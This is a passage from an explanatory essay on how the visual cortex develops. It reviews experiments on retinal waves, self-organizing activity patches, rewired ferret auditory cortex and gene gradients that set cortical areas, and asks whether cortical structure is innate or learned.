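V1's inhibitory neurons also change after the eyes open. Kuhlman, Tring and Trachtenberg found in 2011 that fast-spiking cells in mice, a common inhibitory type, start out with a preferred angle and lose it with visual experience. Other work on mice suggests that this broadening of inhibition sharpens the excitatory cells' preferences. Many neuroscientists believe that inhibition is too weak at eye opening for V1 to learn, and that learning starts only when inhibition catches up with excitation. Gorzek and Trachtenberg disagree, citing recordings in which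 the ratio of excitation to inhibition was the same at eye opening as one to two weeks later. They think inhibition stabilizes what V1 has learned rather than allowing learning to start.

### Strong responses that change each time

Most of these experiments averaged a neuron's responses over many presentations of the same grating. An average can't distinguish a neuron that responds weakly from one that responds strongly but unpredictably. *The nature-nurture transform underlying the emergence of reliable cortical representations* (Trägenap, Whitney and colleagues, 2022 preprint; final version in Nature Neuroscience, 2025) examined responses to single presentations instead.

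The researchers gave ferrets a protein that glows when neurons are active, then filmed the surface of V1 while the animals watched gratings move in 16 directions. They opened the eyes of four animals early and recorded from them two or three days before normal eye opening. They also recorded from 11 animals on the day of eye opening and from 11 between four and seven days later. In five animals they also filmed individual neurons.

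Before the ferrets had any visual experience, a grating produced a strong response in V1, with clear patches of active neurons much like those in older animals. But the same grating activated different patches each time it was shown, and the pattern of activity drifted while the grating was still on the screen. A single response was therefore a poor guide to the grating's angle. Four days after eye opening, the same grating produced nearly the same pattern each time, and the pattern held steady. The map of angles that earlier researchers saw at eye opening was faint because they had averaged many strong but inconsistent responses.

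Trägenap and colleagues also compared these responses with V1's spontaneous activity, which also forms patches. The first responses to gratings resembled the spontaneous patterns only a little, though more than random patterns did. After a few days of vision, the resemblance was several times stronger. The weak initial resemblance suggests that V1 did not already contain a finished set of patterns for different angles, since the first gratings should then have evoked those patterns.

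To check that vision caused the change, the researchers stitched both eyes of three ferrets shut for a week from the normal time of eye opening. V1's responses in these animals remained about as unreliable as at eye opening, and were clearly less reliable than in two ferrets of the same age that could see. The sample is small. Stitched lids also let in blurred light, which does more damage than darkness in ferrets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lacking normal vision from the effect of blurred light.

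### Bringing inputs into line with the network

Trägenap and colleagues suggest that the first visual signals don't fit the connections among V1's own neurons. *Learning to see* (2025), a news release from FIAS, Trägenap's institute in Frankfurt, compares this to a marble run. A marble dropped in the wrong place could end up anywhere, but one dropped at the top of a track follows it every time.

Their model shows how this could work. It is a network whose units excite or inhibit one another through random connections. Any such network amplifies some patterns of activity more than others, because the units active in those patterns happen to support one another. If the input matches a pattern, the steady response to it is

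response = input ÷ (1 − λ)

where λ measures how strongly the pattern feeds back on itself. With λ = 0.8, the network amplifies its input fivefold, and with λ = 0 it does not amplify it at all.

Take a network with just two patterns, A with λ = 0.8 and B with λ = 0. A grating delivers an input of size 2, and random noise of size 1 is added to each pattern. If the grating's input matches A, the signal in the response has size 10, with noise of size 5 in A and 1 in B. The signal's share of the total power is

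10² ÷ (10² + 5² + 1²) = 79%

so two presentations of the grating will produce similar patterns. If the same input matches B, the signal has size 2 and the noise is unchanged, which gives

2² ÷ (2² + 5² + 1²) = 13%

Now most of the response is amplified noise, and it differs each time. Noise alone would produce just as much activity in the pattern the network amplifies most, so the response can be strong and still give the animal very little information. The network's internal connections are the same in both cases.

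The model predicts that in older ferrets, the responses most like spontaneous activity should also be the steadiest. The recordings match this prediction. In one example, a response that matched spontaneous activity poorly had a correlation of 0.63 between its patterns at one and three seconds after the grating appeared. For a response that matched three times as well, the correlation was 0.90. This is consistent with the model, but it doesn't establish which connections change to align the input and the network.

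Augusto Lempel, Trägenap and colleagues looked directly for the mismatch in a second ferret study, published in Neuron in 2025. In layers 2 and 3, neurons with the same preferred angle form strongly connected patches, which receive visual signals from layer 4. According to FIAS's *Learning to see is teamwork* (2025), the researchers recorded individual neurons' firing with electrodes while filming the wider network, and also recorded voltages inside single cells.

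In ferrets without visual experience, the angle that active layer 4 neurons preferred had no consistent relation to the angle preferred by the active patches above them. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Learns to See* gives the example of neurons that signalled horizontal lines while patches for vertical lines were active. With experience, layer 4 neurons became better at distinguishing angles, and patches strongly connected to one another came to receive signals about similar angles. In the researchers' model, the first change could not produce reliable responses without the second. The model also predicted how the preferences of cells in layers 2 and 3 would change during a long response, and voltage recordings matched the prediction.

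A related conference paper by Nguyen, Lempel and colleagues (2025) reports that at eye opening, layer 4 is less selective for angle than layers 2 and 3, and that its activity has no spatial relation to theirs. The upper layers may therefore form their patches without guidance from layer 4. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that layer 4 develops its selectivity without good vision, while the upper layers need good vision to develop theirs. Both could be true, since layer 4 might become more selective with age whether or not the animal can see, and ferrets tested after visual experience are also older than those tested before it.

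Lempel thinks the early patches prepare V1 to learn quickly, because visual signals only have to fit into a network that is already organized. This is plausible, but testing it would require a V1 learning without the patches. Trägenap has proposed checking whether AI systems learn faster when engineers give them a similar starting structure.

### Are the first connections random?

A neuron's preferences are only indirect evidence about its connections. Ho Ko and colleagues examined both in the same cells. They imaged the activity of V1 neurons in a mouse as it watched gratings and natural films. Then they removed the brain, cut it into slices, found the same neurons under the microscope, and put electrodes into as many as six at once. By making one neuron fire and recording from the others, they could tell which were connected.

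In adult mice, neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the visual cortex are more likely to be connected if they respond to similar things. In *The emergence of functional microcircuits in visual cortex*, Ko, Cossell and colleagues (2013) found that this arrangement mostly develops after the eyes open, which suggests that evolution does not supply it ready-made. At eye opening, neurons were connected about as often as in older mice (58 of 353 possible connections, or 16%, against 22% later), but two neurons with the same preferred angle were no more likely to be connected than two with different ones. By about day 24 after birth, neurons with similar preferences were more likely to be connected.

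This is the closest anyone has come to finding random starting weights in the neocortex, and it supports Byrnes's view, at least for these connections. But in a follow-up experiment in 2014, Ko and colleagues raised mice in complete darkness from just before their eyes opened until they were about three weeks old, and the mice's V1 neurons still formed selective connections. Pairs that preferred similar angles were more than twice as likely to be connected as pairs that preferred perpendicular ones, and the likelihood of connection rose with similarity as steeply as in mice that could see.

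Vision did matter for more complicated preferences. In dark-raised mice, as in mice with normal vision, neurons that responded alike to natural films were more likely to be connected, but the relationship was weaker. Vision was also necessary for removing connections. In normal mice, neurons that don't respond to visual stimuli lose most of their connections with one another and end up less than a quarter as likely to be connected as responsive neurons. The unresponsive neurons in dark-raised mice kept these connections.

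So the connections among these neurons start with no detectable order and become orderly without visual input. Ko and colleagues suggest that spontaneous activity from the retina or thalamus continues in the dark and strengthens connections between neurons that fire together. Since the inputs to these neurons already have their mature spatial layout when the eyes open, neurons with similar inputs would tend to fire together even without images. An engineer might get the same result with random connections, a simple learning rule and a well-organized source of signals.

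The statistics are not strong. Only some of the 353 tested connections were between neurons with clear preferences, so Ko and colleagues could have missed a weak relationship at eye opening. The later relationships were only moderately significant, and just six mice were raised in the dark. The experiment also compared how often neurons connect but did not compare the strength of each synapse. But Gu and Cang (2016), in *Binocular matching of thalamocortical and intracortical circuits in the mouse visual cortex*, found something similar in layer 4 when they used light to separate a neuron's input from the thalamus from its input from other cortical neurons. In young mice, the signals from the thalamus already matched slightly between the two eyes, but the match was lost because the connections within the cortex were still random, especially those serving the ipsilateral eye.

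The research that Jan mentioned to Byrnes looked at sister neurons, which come from the same parent cell. In mice, sister neurons are more likely to connect to each other than to unrelated neighbours, and they tend to prefer similar angles, so ancestry can bias which connections form before vision has any effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ko and colleagues. A neuron has many more unrelated neighbours than sisters, so a sample of neighbouring pairs could look random even if the few sisters among them were wired together. A rule such as "connect to your sisters" is also short enough for any genome to encode. It helps V1 begin grouping similar neurons, but the angle each group prefers still depends on the retina, spontaneous activity and chance.

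## Whether activity before sensory experience counts as learning

Ferrets develop orientation selectivity even if they are kept in darkness from before the age when light can reach V1 through their closed lids, according to *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence*. Orientation selectivity therefore does not require any vision, which leaves three possible sources. Genes might specify the connections through chemical signals, without neural firing. A learning rule might build them from spontaneous activity such as retinal waves. Or the connections between neighbouring cortical neurons might arrange the cortex's activity into regular patterns, a process called self-organization. The three can work together, since genes build the retina that produces the waves.

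To tell them apart, researchers remove a source of activity and see what order remains. If only one explanation were true, we would expect these results:

| What researchers remove | Genes alone | Learning from retinal waves | Self-organization in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal waves, throughout development | Order forms | Order fails to form or is blurred | Order forms |
| Firing in the cortex, throughout development | Order forms | Order fails to form | Order fails to form |
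| Signals from the eyes, for a few hours | Order remains | Order remains, because the connections have already changed | Order remains |

The last row matters because some of the best-known experiments silence the eyes only briefly. They can show whether the cortex needs signals from the eyes to produce a pattern at that moment, but not whether it needed them earlier to build the connections.

Even a long removal of the waves can mislead, because it may not distinguish instructive activity, whose pattern determines what develops, from permissive activity, which only allows development to proceed. If neurons need some firing to mature at all, removing the waves will do damage in either case. The better test is to change the waves' pattern while keeping the amount of firing the same, which is much harder.

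### Mice with altered waves

Mouse retinal waves come in three stages. According to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves*, the first lasts from the sixteenth day of gestation to birth, the second covers the first ten days after birth, and the third begins around day 10. Waves in the second stage occur about once a minute and depend on the signalling chemical acetylcholine. Mice that lack one part of its receptor have far fewer waves in the first two stages, but the third stage remains.

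*Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* reports that disrupting the waves makes the connections from the thalamus to V1 less precise. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* describes an experiment in which a drug made spontaneous activity more frequent in young ferrets, and neurons in their thalamus came to respond to smaller parts of the visual field sooner than usual. These results are evidence that genes don't act alone, but they don't show that the pattern of the waves mattered.

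The same review warns against generalizing from mice. In mice, fibres from the two eyes don't separate properly when the waves are smaller. In ferrets, the fibres separated normally even after researchers shrank the waves by killing the cells that generate them. But wave sizes are hard to compare between species, so the ferrets may have had enough activity left for the fibres to separate.

A preference for edges at particular angles can evidently develop without the waves in one part of the visual system and depend on them in another. In *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map*, Vita, Orsi and colleagues (2024) found that about 30% of the cells they recorded in the mouse retina have such a preference, and that the most common angle varies with position on the retina. They compared thousands of these cells in normal mice, mice without the receptor part, and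 mice raised in the dark, which also weakens the third stage of waves, and found a nearly identical map in all three groups. But the mutation that removes the receptor part does disturb orientation selectivity in the superior colliculus, which receives signals from the retina.

It is hard to work out how the waves affect the retina's preferences for direction of motion. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* reports that mice without the receptor part almost completely lose the retina's selectivity for horizontal motion, while visual experience makes little difference. The paper calls the mechanism "a mystery". Waves moving in a consistent direction cannot be enough to train the retina to detect that direction, because the mutant mice's waves still had the normal directional bias when the mice were 9 to 11 days old.

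### Removing an eye, and silencing it

Removing an eye stops its waves, but it also removes the fibres the eye would have sent to the brain. Lu, Laing and Olavarria (2021), in *Blockade of retinal or cortical activity*, separated the two effects in rats. Fibres from the opposite half of the brain normally form patches in V1 by the tenth day after birth, but not if researchers remove one eye a few days earlier. Lu and colleagues left the eye in place and injected it daily on days 6 to 9 with tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops neurons from firing. In other rats they injected V1 itself on days 7 to 9. The patches still formed in both groups.

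The eye must therefore contribute something besides firing during those days. The experiment doesn't rule out a role for earlier activity, and it concerns long-distance fibres, not the preferences of individual neurons. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms* reports that suppressing activity in the cortex leaves orientation selectivity in single neurons largely intact but disrupts how connections between neurons reorganize. This fits the idea that a cortical neuron can get its preferred angle from the few thalamic fibres that happen to reach it. Grouping similar neurons into a network, however, seems to need activity.

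### Waves that resemble forward movement

From about day 8 to day 11 after birth, just before mice open their eyes, waves of activity tend to cross their retinas from the temple side toward the nose side. When a mouse runs forward, the image of its surroundings moves across the retina in the same direction. The waves thus give a mouse that has barely walked a crude imitation of what it will see when it runs. Their directional bias comes from uneven inhibition in the retina, which involves some of the same cells that detect motion in adults.

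Vita and colleagues note that direction selectivity in the superior colliculus depends on the waves' direction of travel. This is stronger evidence of instruction than any experiment that only removes the waves, because it shows that their pattern affects the result. But the superior colliculus is in the brainstem, which Byrnes excludes from the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. Either his boundary is in the wrong place, or waves can also train circuits that he would not describe as learning from scratch.

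### Touch maps before birth

Spontaneous activity also occurs in the touch system. In a mouse's touch cortex, clusters of cells called barrels form a map of the whiskers, with one barrel for each whisker. Antón-Bolaños and colleagues (2019), in *Prenatal Activity From Thalamic Neurons Governs The Emergence Of Functional Cortical Maps*, found that the map's columns already exist in the embryo, before any sensory input, at a time when waves of activity cross the thalamus. Without these waves, the cortical circuits became too excitable. They concluded that the thalamic activity governs the emergence of the map. Researchers had long believed that signals from the whiskers after birth determined the size and sharpness of the barrels.

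The waves also pass between the parts of the thalamus that serve different senses. *Prenatal thalamic waves regulate cortical area size prior to sensory processing* reports that removing the eyes of mouse embryos before thalamic fibres had reached the cortex made the whisker area grow larger than normal. The expansion was under way in the first week after birth, before the mice had used their whiskers to explore. Changing the frequency of the thalamic waves could also enlarge the area. *Prenatal tuning of thalamic spontaneous activity patterns regulates somatosensory map resolution* reports that removing the main whiskers before birth sharpened the normally blurry map of the whiskers on the upper lip.

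These results make it harder to attribute the map to either genes or learning. An embryo's genes guide thalamic fibres to roughly the right place, but the size and sharpness of the map depend on activity in the thalamus, which in turn depends on which sense organs the embryo has. The brain can adjust to a missing eye before the animal has tried to see. But this adjustment changes how much cortex each body part gets, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the embryo learns what objects feel like.

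### How uniform input becomes evenly spaced patches

Self-organization can arise from simple local connections. Suppose each cortical neuron excites its close neighbours and inhibits neurons somewhat farther away, and the whole sheet receives nearly uniform input. Small differences in the input make some neurons fire slightly more than others. These neurons and their neighbours excite each other, so the group grows more active. The group also suppresses the neurons around it, which then inhibit the neurons beyond them less, so a second active group can form farther out. This process repeats across the sheet and produces regularly spaced patches of activity.

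A row of neurons makes the arithmetic easy. Let each neuron excite its two nearest neighbours with strength 0.36, and inhibit the four neurons two and three places away with strength 0.18 each. If every neuron is equally active, excitation and inhibition cancel:

(2 × 0.36) − (4 × 0.18) = 0

The network therefore does not amplify uniform activity. Now suppose activity rises and falls smoothly along the row, with a peak at every sixth neuron. If we measure activity relative to the average and call the peak 1, the neurons one, two and three places from a peak have activities of 0.5, −0.5 and −1. A neuron at the peak gets excitation from its active neighbours and is also released from inhibition by the quiet neurons farther away, so its total feedback is

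(2 × 0.36 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.18 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.18 × 1) = 0.9

In Trägenap and colleagues' model, the network amplifies this pattern by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, so an unevenness of 5% in the input becomes 50%. A pattern in which every second neuron is active has a feedback of −0.72, so it shrinks to 58% of its original size. The connections determine the distance between peaks, and chance differences in the input determine where the peaks fall.

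Mulholland, Kaschube and Smith (2024), in *Self-organization of modular activity in immature cortical networks*, tested this mechanism in ferrets about a week before their eyes opened. They gave V1 neurons one protein that makes them fire in response to light and another that glows when they are active. They then lit the surface of V1 evenly, 40 times in each of eight animals. The cortex responded with patches of activity about 0.82 millimetres apart. The spacing hardly changed, but the patches appeared in different places from one trial to the next, as the mechanism predicts.

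Mulholland and colleagues next silenced the thalamus in three animals. Uniform light still produced patches as distinct as before. When they instead blocked excitatory signals between cortical neurons, the light still activated V1, but the patches disappeared. In one animal, their measure of patch regularity fell from 0.19 to 0.01. The connections inside the cortex were therefore sufficient and necessary to turn uniform stimulation into patches.

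They also projected patterns of light onto V1. The light influenced where patches appeared but did not fully determine it, so the cortex was neither simply copying its input nor activating a fixed set of patches. A single response resembled the projected pattern only slightly, with a correlation of 0.13, but the average over many trials had a correlation of 0.42. When the stripes of light were too narrow or too wide to match the cortex's own spacing, single responses kept that spacing, while the averages fell between it and the spacing of the light.

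The wiring behind this is still uncertain. The simplest version of the mechanism requires inhibitory connections that reach farther than excitatory ones, but most measurements in visual cortex find that excitation reaches at least as far. Mulholland and colleagues point out that excitatory neurons could produce long-range inhibition by quickly exciting inhibitory ones.

### From activity to connections

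*Distributed network interactions and their emergence in developing neocortex* (Smith, Hein and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier experiment that recorded spontaneous activity in ferret V1 before the eyes opened. Patches several millimetres apart tended to become active together, although few connections spanning that distance had formed. Silencing the retina or the thalamus did not change which patches were active together. A model with only local connections reproduced the result, because activity could spread from neighbour to neighbour. The spontaneous patterns also partly predicted the map of preferred angles that developed later.

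Activity before sensory experience could be a first step in learning. Nautilus' *Surprising Network Activity in the Immature Brain* explains the proposal that local connections make distant patches of neurons fire together, and that neurons that fire together then form long-range connections. The active patches can appear within a fraction of a second, without any change in connection weights, so producing them is not learning. Learning would begin only when the repeated activity changed the connections, which was still a prediction when the study came out.

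*Spontaneous Retinal Waves Can Generate Long-Range Horizontal Connectivity in Visual Cortex* presents a rival model, in which retinal waves first build long-range connections between V1 neurons that prefer the same angle, and those connections then produce the spontaneous patterns. Silencing the retina after the connections had formed would leave the patterns unchanged, as Smith and colleagues found, so their experiment alone can't rule the model out. But the model explains the youngest animals less well, because long-range connections are still sparse at that age and Mulholland and colleagues could push the patches into new arrangements with light. Retinal waves might still have shaped the short connections earlier.

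In rodents, silencing both eyes reduced firing by about 87% in the thalamus and 67% in visual cortex, according to *An excitatory cortical feedback loop gates retinal wave transmission in rodent thalamus*. This is compatible with the ferret results, because a cortex can get most of its activity from the eyes and still impose its own pattern on it. *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex* (Wosniack, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes local events in young mice that start in the retina from those that start in the cortex and involve most of its neurons at once.

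Self-organization can give V1 a layout in which similar neurons are grouped into evenly spaced patches. It does not determine which patch will prefer vertical edges, or whether the patches will respond to edges at all. The same mechanism would produce the same kind of layout in a sheet of neurons that received sounds, so what the neurons respond to has to come from their inputs. Trägenap and colleagues found that the first responses to gratings barely resemble spontaneous patterns, which suggests that much of the matching of inputs to this layout is still to be done when the eyes open.

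### Brain tissue without senses

A brain organoid is a small lump of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. It has no eyes, ears or skin, so any order in its firing must develop without sensory signals. *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids* reports recordings of spontaneous firing in organoids. The neurons seemed to form many weak connections around a much smaller core of strong ones. A benzodiazepine, a drug that strengthens inhibition, made the firing more uniform and reduced the share of weak connections.

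Human neurons can form an organized network without a body. But the researchers inferred the connections from the timing of the neurons' firing, and two neurons can fire in a consistent order because a third drives both, even if they aren't connected to each other. More importantly, an organoid's neurons fire for months without sensory input, and this activity could change their connections throughout. The network's organization might therefore come from genes, self-organization or learning. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to grow organoids whose neurons could not fire and compare their connections with those in ordinary organoids.

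Organoids are also poor models of a newborn's cortex. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* describes a dispute over whether their networks can mature without inputs and outputs. The gene activity of one type resembled that of a fetal brain at 19 to 24 weeks. Byrnes's definition depends on whether signals are useful to an animal, and we can't tell whether an organoid's signals would be, because it isn't part of one.

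### Training artificial networks on waves

Computer models can show whether retinal waves contain enough information to produce the cell responses seen in V1. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* (Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott, 2014) used a learning rule that extracts features that change slowly over time. The rule suits vision because the signals from single points change rapidly as an object moves, while the object stays the same. Trained on simulated waves, it produced units like V1's complex cells, which respond to an edge at one angle even if the edge shifts slightly. Other researchers had already used different rules to obtain simpler edge detectors from waves.

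Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, looked beyond V1. They trained transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of waves, using settings based on recordings from chicks. The training made the network represent images from the same 300-millisecond window as similar and images from different times as different. After training, early layers distinguished edges by angle, while later layers grouped objects by shape instead of color and their units responded to larger parts of the image. The transformers had none of this structure before training, and more training images made all three effects stronger.

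Pandey and colleagues' experiment shows that a fairly general learner can get a good deal of visual structure from waves, without anyone specifying it in the starting weights. Their conclusion that brains and transformers learn in common ways goes too far. If several quite different learning rules all produce edge detectors from waves, then finding edge detectors is weak evidence about which rule the cortex uses. The shift from color to shape may also happen simply because the waves give a network nothing to learn about color.

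It is less clear how much training on retinal waves helps with real images. *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (2023) describes a convolutional network trained on simulated waves and recordings from real retinas. The network was significantly better than an untrained one at recognizing objects that had changed position, but only slightly better at classifying natural images. *ReWaRD* (2023) also used convolutional networks and reports a more favourable result, with a gain similar to that from a leading pretraining method. The two papers make different comparisons, so both could be right. A convolutional network also starts with a strong bias toward local patterns, which leaves less for it to learn from the waves.

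In *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* (2019), spontaneous activity organizes a growing collection of units into layers. Random firing can therefore help produce a network's architecture, but this result doesn't show whether the finished network learns any faster.

### Who chose the training data?

Byrnes can accept nearly all of this evidence. If retinal waves are fake sensory data, a cortex that trains on them before birth or before the eyes open is still learning from scratch. His critics can reply that evolution shaped the data. A mouse whose retinal waves resemble what it would see while moving forward has inherited information about the world, even if its genes don't specify any individual synapse in its cortex.

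*Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024) describes an artificial version of this arrangement. Before the network receives any signals from its environment, a generator feeds it spontaneous activity:

next signal = current signal + α × (μ − current signal) + noise

The signal varies at random but keeps returning toward an average, μ, at a speed set by α. Optimization adjusts μ and α for each input, along with how strongly the noise is correlated across inputs. The network then changes its connections by the same rules it will later use on real signals.

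Such a generator can be very compact. With 10 inputs, it needs 75 numbers: 10 averages, 10 speeds and 55 to describe the noise. If those inputs connect to 1,000 neurons, the generator can influence 10,000 weights. For example, if it makes inputs 1 and 2 fire together, a rule that strengthens connections from inputs that fire together will make many neurons respond to the pair. Evolution can therefore put information into the training data as well as into the architecture, learning rule and starting weights. The genomic bottleneck does not prevent this as long as the data follow a simple pattern.

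Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "innate" and "learned" mean. Gorzek and Trachtenberg call the waves part of an innate mechanism, but also write that all aspects of visual cortical development appear to depend on activity. These claims are consistent if "innate" means that the animal needs no experience of the world. Zador could call a synapse innate and Byrnes could call the same synapse learned, and no recording would show who was right.

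They could still disagree about facts, such as whether the cortex uses the same learning rule before and after the eyes open. Behpour and colleagues think it could, but this is hard to reconcile with the finding that ferrets learned irregular motion only if they had no prior visual experience. Perhaps the rule stays the same and only its settings change. They could also disagree about whether V1 needs the particular pattern of the waves to mature, or just enough firing. An experimenter could test this by replacing the waves with an equally strong but unnatural pattern. If V1 neurons came to prefer that pattern, the waves would be training data in a strong sense. If V1 developed normally, the waves would only enable its development, and its order would have to come from genes or self-organization.

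## Whether one area of cortex can do another's work

A more drastic test of how much a cortical area depends on its input is to send it signals from a different sense. If cortical uniformity is right, auditory cortex connected to the eyes should learn to process images.

In *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025) summarize two long-standing accounts of how cortical areas come to differ. In Pasko Rakic's protomap hypothesis, chemical gradients in the embryo mark the dividing cells that produce the cortex's neurons, and the neurons inherit these marks. In the protocortex hypothesis, associated with Dennis O'Leary, the neurons first form a uniform sheet, and outside influences, mainly fibres from the thalamus, later give each part its identity.

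The protocortex hypothesis fits cortical uniformity better, but the protomap hypothesis, if true, wouldn't refute uniformity. Genes could mark out an area early and set only its learning rate and long-distance connections, and Byrnes allows both to differ between areas.

### Ferrets whose eyes feed the auditory cortex

The best-known test, from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT, involved surgery on ferrets, which are suitable because the fibres from their thalamus have not yet entered the cortex at birth. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, researchers first tried this kind of surgery on newborn hamsters.

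In one-day-old ferrets, surgeons destroyed the superior colliculus, a major target of the retina, and cut off the auditory thalamus's usual input. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus. The surgeons left the cortex and its connections with the thalamus intact, so visual signals reached the primary auditory cortex (A1) by the route that normally carries auditory signals.

A1 normally contains a map of sound frequency, which has only one dimension, from low to high. Roe, Pallas and colleagues found in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* that the rewired A1 contained a map of visual space instead.

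In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) looked for orientation selectivity. They showed gratings to four rewired ferrets and three normal ones while filming changes in the light reflected from the cortex, which reveal where neurons are active. They also recorded from single neurons and injected a tracer to map connections between cells across the cortical surface.

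| | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | no visual map found |
| Average firing of neurons driven by vision, in pulses per second | 14.2 | 13.7 | – |
| Patches of connected cells around one injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Average size of these patches | smallest | intermediate | largest |
| Regularity of the connections | highest | intermediate | lowest |

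Neurons in the rewired A1 were as selective for angle and for direction of motion as neurons in V1. A neighbouring auditory area also developed a map of preferred angles. As in V1, long connections tended to link patches that preferred similar angles. But the map was less orderly than V1's, with larger patches, less regular spacing and a quarter as many pinwheels. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) report in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* that connections between the two halves of the brain also changed.

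These results fit the self-organization that Mulholland and colleagues found in ferret V1. If auditory cortex organizes itself in the same way, it could develop a map of angles without inherited instructions about vision.

The experiment can't show whether the map is untidy because of something auditory cortex inherits for processing sound or because of the signals the rewired A1 receives. Sharma and colleagues point out that these signals differ from V1's. Most of the retinal input to the rewired A1 comes from W cells, while V1 gets its input from X and Y cells. A1 might have produced a tidier map from V1's usual input.

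### Did the ferrets see or hear the light?

The ferret can use a map of angles in its auditory cortex only if the rest of its brain can interpret it. Many researchers had assumed that activity in auditory cortex always produces a sensation of sound, just as pressing on a closed eye produces flashes of light. Sandra Pallas began an experiment on this question in Sur's laboratory, and Laurie von Melchner completed it, according to Georgia State University.

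In the experiment described in Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), the researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. The ferret first learned to go left when it saw a light with the normal side of its brain, and right when it heard a sound. Then the researchers showed a light to the rewired side. If the ferret experienced this light as a sound, it should have gone right, but it went left.

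*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes two further operations that tested which part of the brain was responsible. The ferrets still responded to the light after researchers destroyed the visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side. When researchers destroyed the rewired A1, the ferrets largely stopped responding to the light but still responded to sound. The rewired auditory cortex was therefore necessary for the behavior.

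The ferrets had only two choices, so the experiment shows only that the light seemed more like a light than a sound to them. It may not have looked normal. Rewired ferrets could also distinguish gratings with stripes of different widths, but their vision was less sharp than normal.

Izraeli (2002) described the reverse experiment, in which sound activated visual parts of the brain in hamsters without eyes. So the exchange seems to work in both directions, at least among the senses. All these animals had surgery at a very early age, and the experiments used only sensory areas. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what an adult's auditory cortex could learn, or whether the areas people use for planning could learn to see.

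### Genes that move the borders

The strongest evidence for a protomap comes from mice with altered genes. Two proteins that control other genes, Pax6 and Emx2, form opposing gradients across the embryonic cortex, with Pax6 most plentiful toward the front and Emx2 toward the back. Each suppresses the other, according to *Multiple Functions of the Dmrt Genes in the Development of the Central Nervous System*.

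A simplified example shows how such gradients could set a border. Let x be the distance from the front of the cortex, running from 0 to 1, and suppose that the amount of Pax6 is 1 − x and the amount of Emx2 is x. If cells take on a "front" identity wherever there is more Pax6, the border falls where

1 − x = x

which is halfway, at x = 0.5. If a mutation halves the amount of Pax6, the border moves to the point where

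0.5 × (1 − x) = x

or x = 0.33. The front area shrinks from a half of the cortex to a third. In a real embryo, the loss of Pax6 would also allow more Emx2, which would move the border even farther forward.

Real mutants change in the same direction. *Progressive loss of PAX6, TBR2, NEUROD and TBR1 mRNA gradients* reports that in mice without working Pax6, areas toward the front and sides shrink, while those toward the back and middle expand. Mice without Emx2 show the opposite change. Researchers located these areas by the activity of other genes, so the results show that inherited signals set an area's position and size, but they don't show how it computes.

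The gradients may also affect an area's job by controlling its inputs. *New insights into the development of the human cerebral cortex* describes evidence from rodents that the gradients regulate cell-surface molecules that help organize the fibres arriving from the thalamus. A gene could therefore make part of the cortex visual just by directing fibres from the visual thalamus to it. In that case, the protomap would determine where the fibres go, and the cortex could still be much the same in each area.

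### Human areas before birth

Recent gene atlases let researchers see when human cortical areas begin to differ. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* (Bhaduri, Sandoval-Espinosa and colleagues, 2021) reports gene activity in 387,141 cells from six areas of neocortex in the second trimester of pregnancy. Cells from the prefrontal cortex, at the front, and V1, at the back, already differed clearly in gene activity. Even the dividing cells that produce neurons showed these differences, as the protomap hypothesis predicts.

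But the patterns changed a great deal as the cells matured, and few matched those in adult brains. Cells also differed more by type than by area. Bhaduri and colleagues sorted them into 138 groups by gene activity, and 104 contained cells from several areas. They concluded that the human cortex has a partial protomap, and that later influences refine it as the protocortex hypothesis describes.

Qian and colleagues examined more than 18 million cells in place in the tissue. Across most of the cortex, the mix of neuron types changed gradually from front to back, but it changed sharply at the border between V1 and its neighbour V2, the secondary visual cortex. This sharp border was absent at 18 weeks of pregnancy but present by week 20, with some types of neuron occurring only on the V1 side. Human fetuses don't open their eyes until about week 26, so what they see cannot have created the border.

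The border didn't appear in dividing cells or in neurons that were still migrating. Qian and colleagues suspect that fibres from the visual thalamus help create it, because they reach the cortex by weeks 12 to 14 and carry spontaneous activity. In macaques, damage to the same fibres prevents V1 from developing its normal structure. If they are right, the protocortex process would help form the area where the protomap might seem most obvious. Qian and colleagues, who include Rakic, argue for combining the two hypotheses.

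In the two atlases, Bhaduri and colleagues found many differences between the dividing cells of different areas, while Qian and colleagues found few. Their methods may explain this. Qian and colleagues began with a panel of only 300 genes, mostly chosen to distinguish cell types, so they could easily have missed a difference spread thinly over many other genes.

Neither atlas shows whether areas compute differently. One of the clearest differences Qian and colleagues found was that layer 4 starts to build synapses earlier in V1 than in V2. An engineer could treat that as a change in timing, since the same learning rule could run in both areas but would have more connections to work on in V1. In adults, the areas look more alike than their functions might suggest, and *A Global Multiregional Proteomic Map of the Human Cerebral Cortex* describes gene activity across the human neocortex as relatively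 homogeneous.

### What visual cortex does in blind people

In April 2000, when the ferret results came out, Sur told Reuters that other areas could take over from damaged visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice" (Bioprocess Online, 2000). People blind from birth provide a natural experiment on whether, conversely, visual cortex can take on other work without signals from the eyes.

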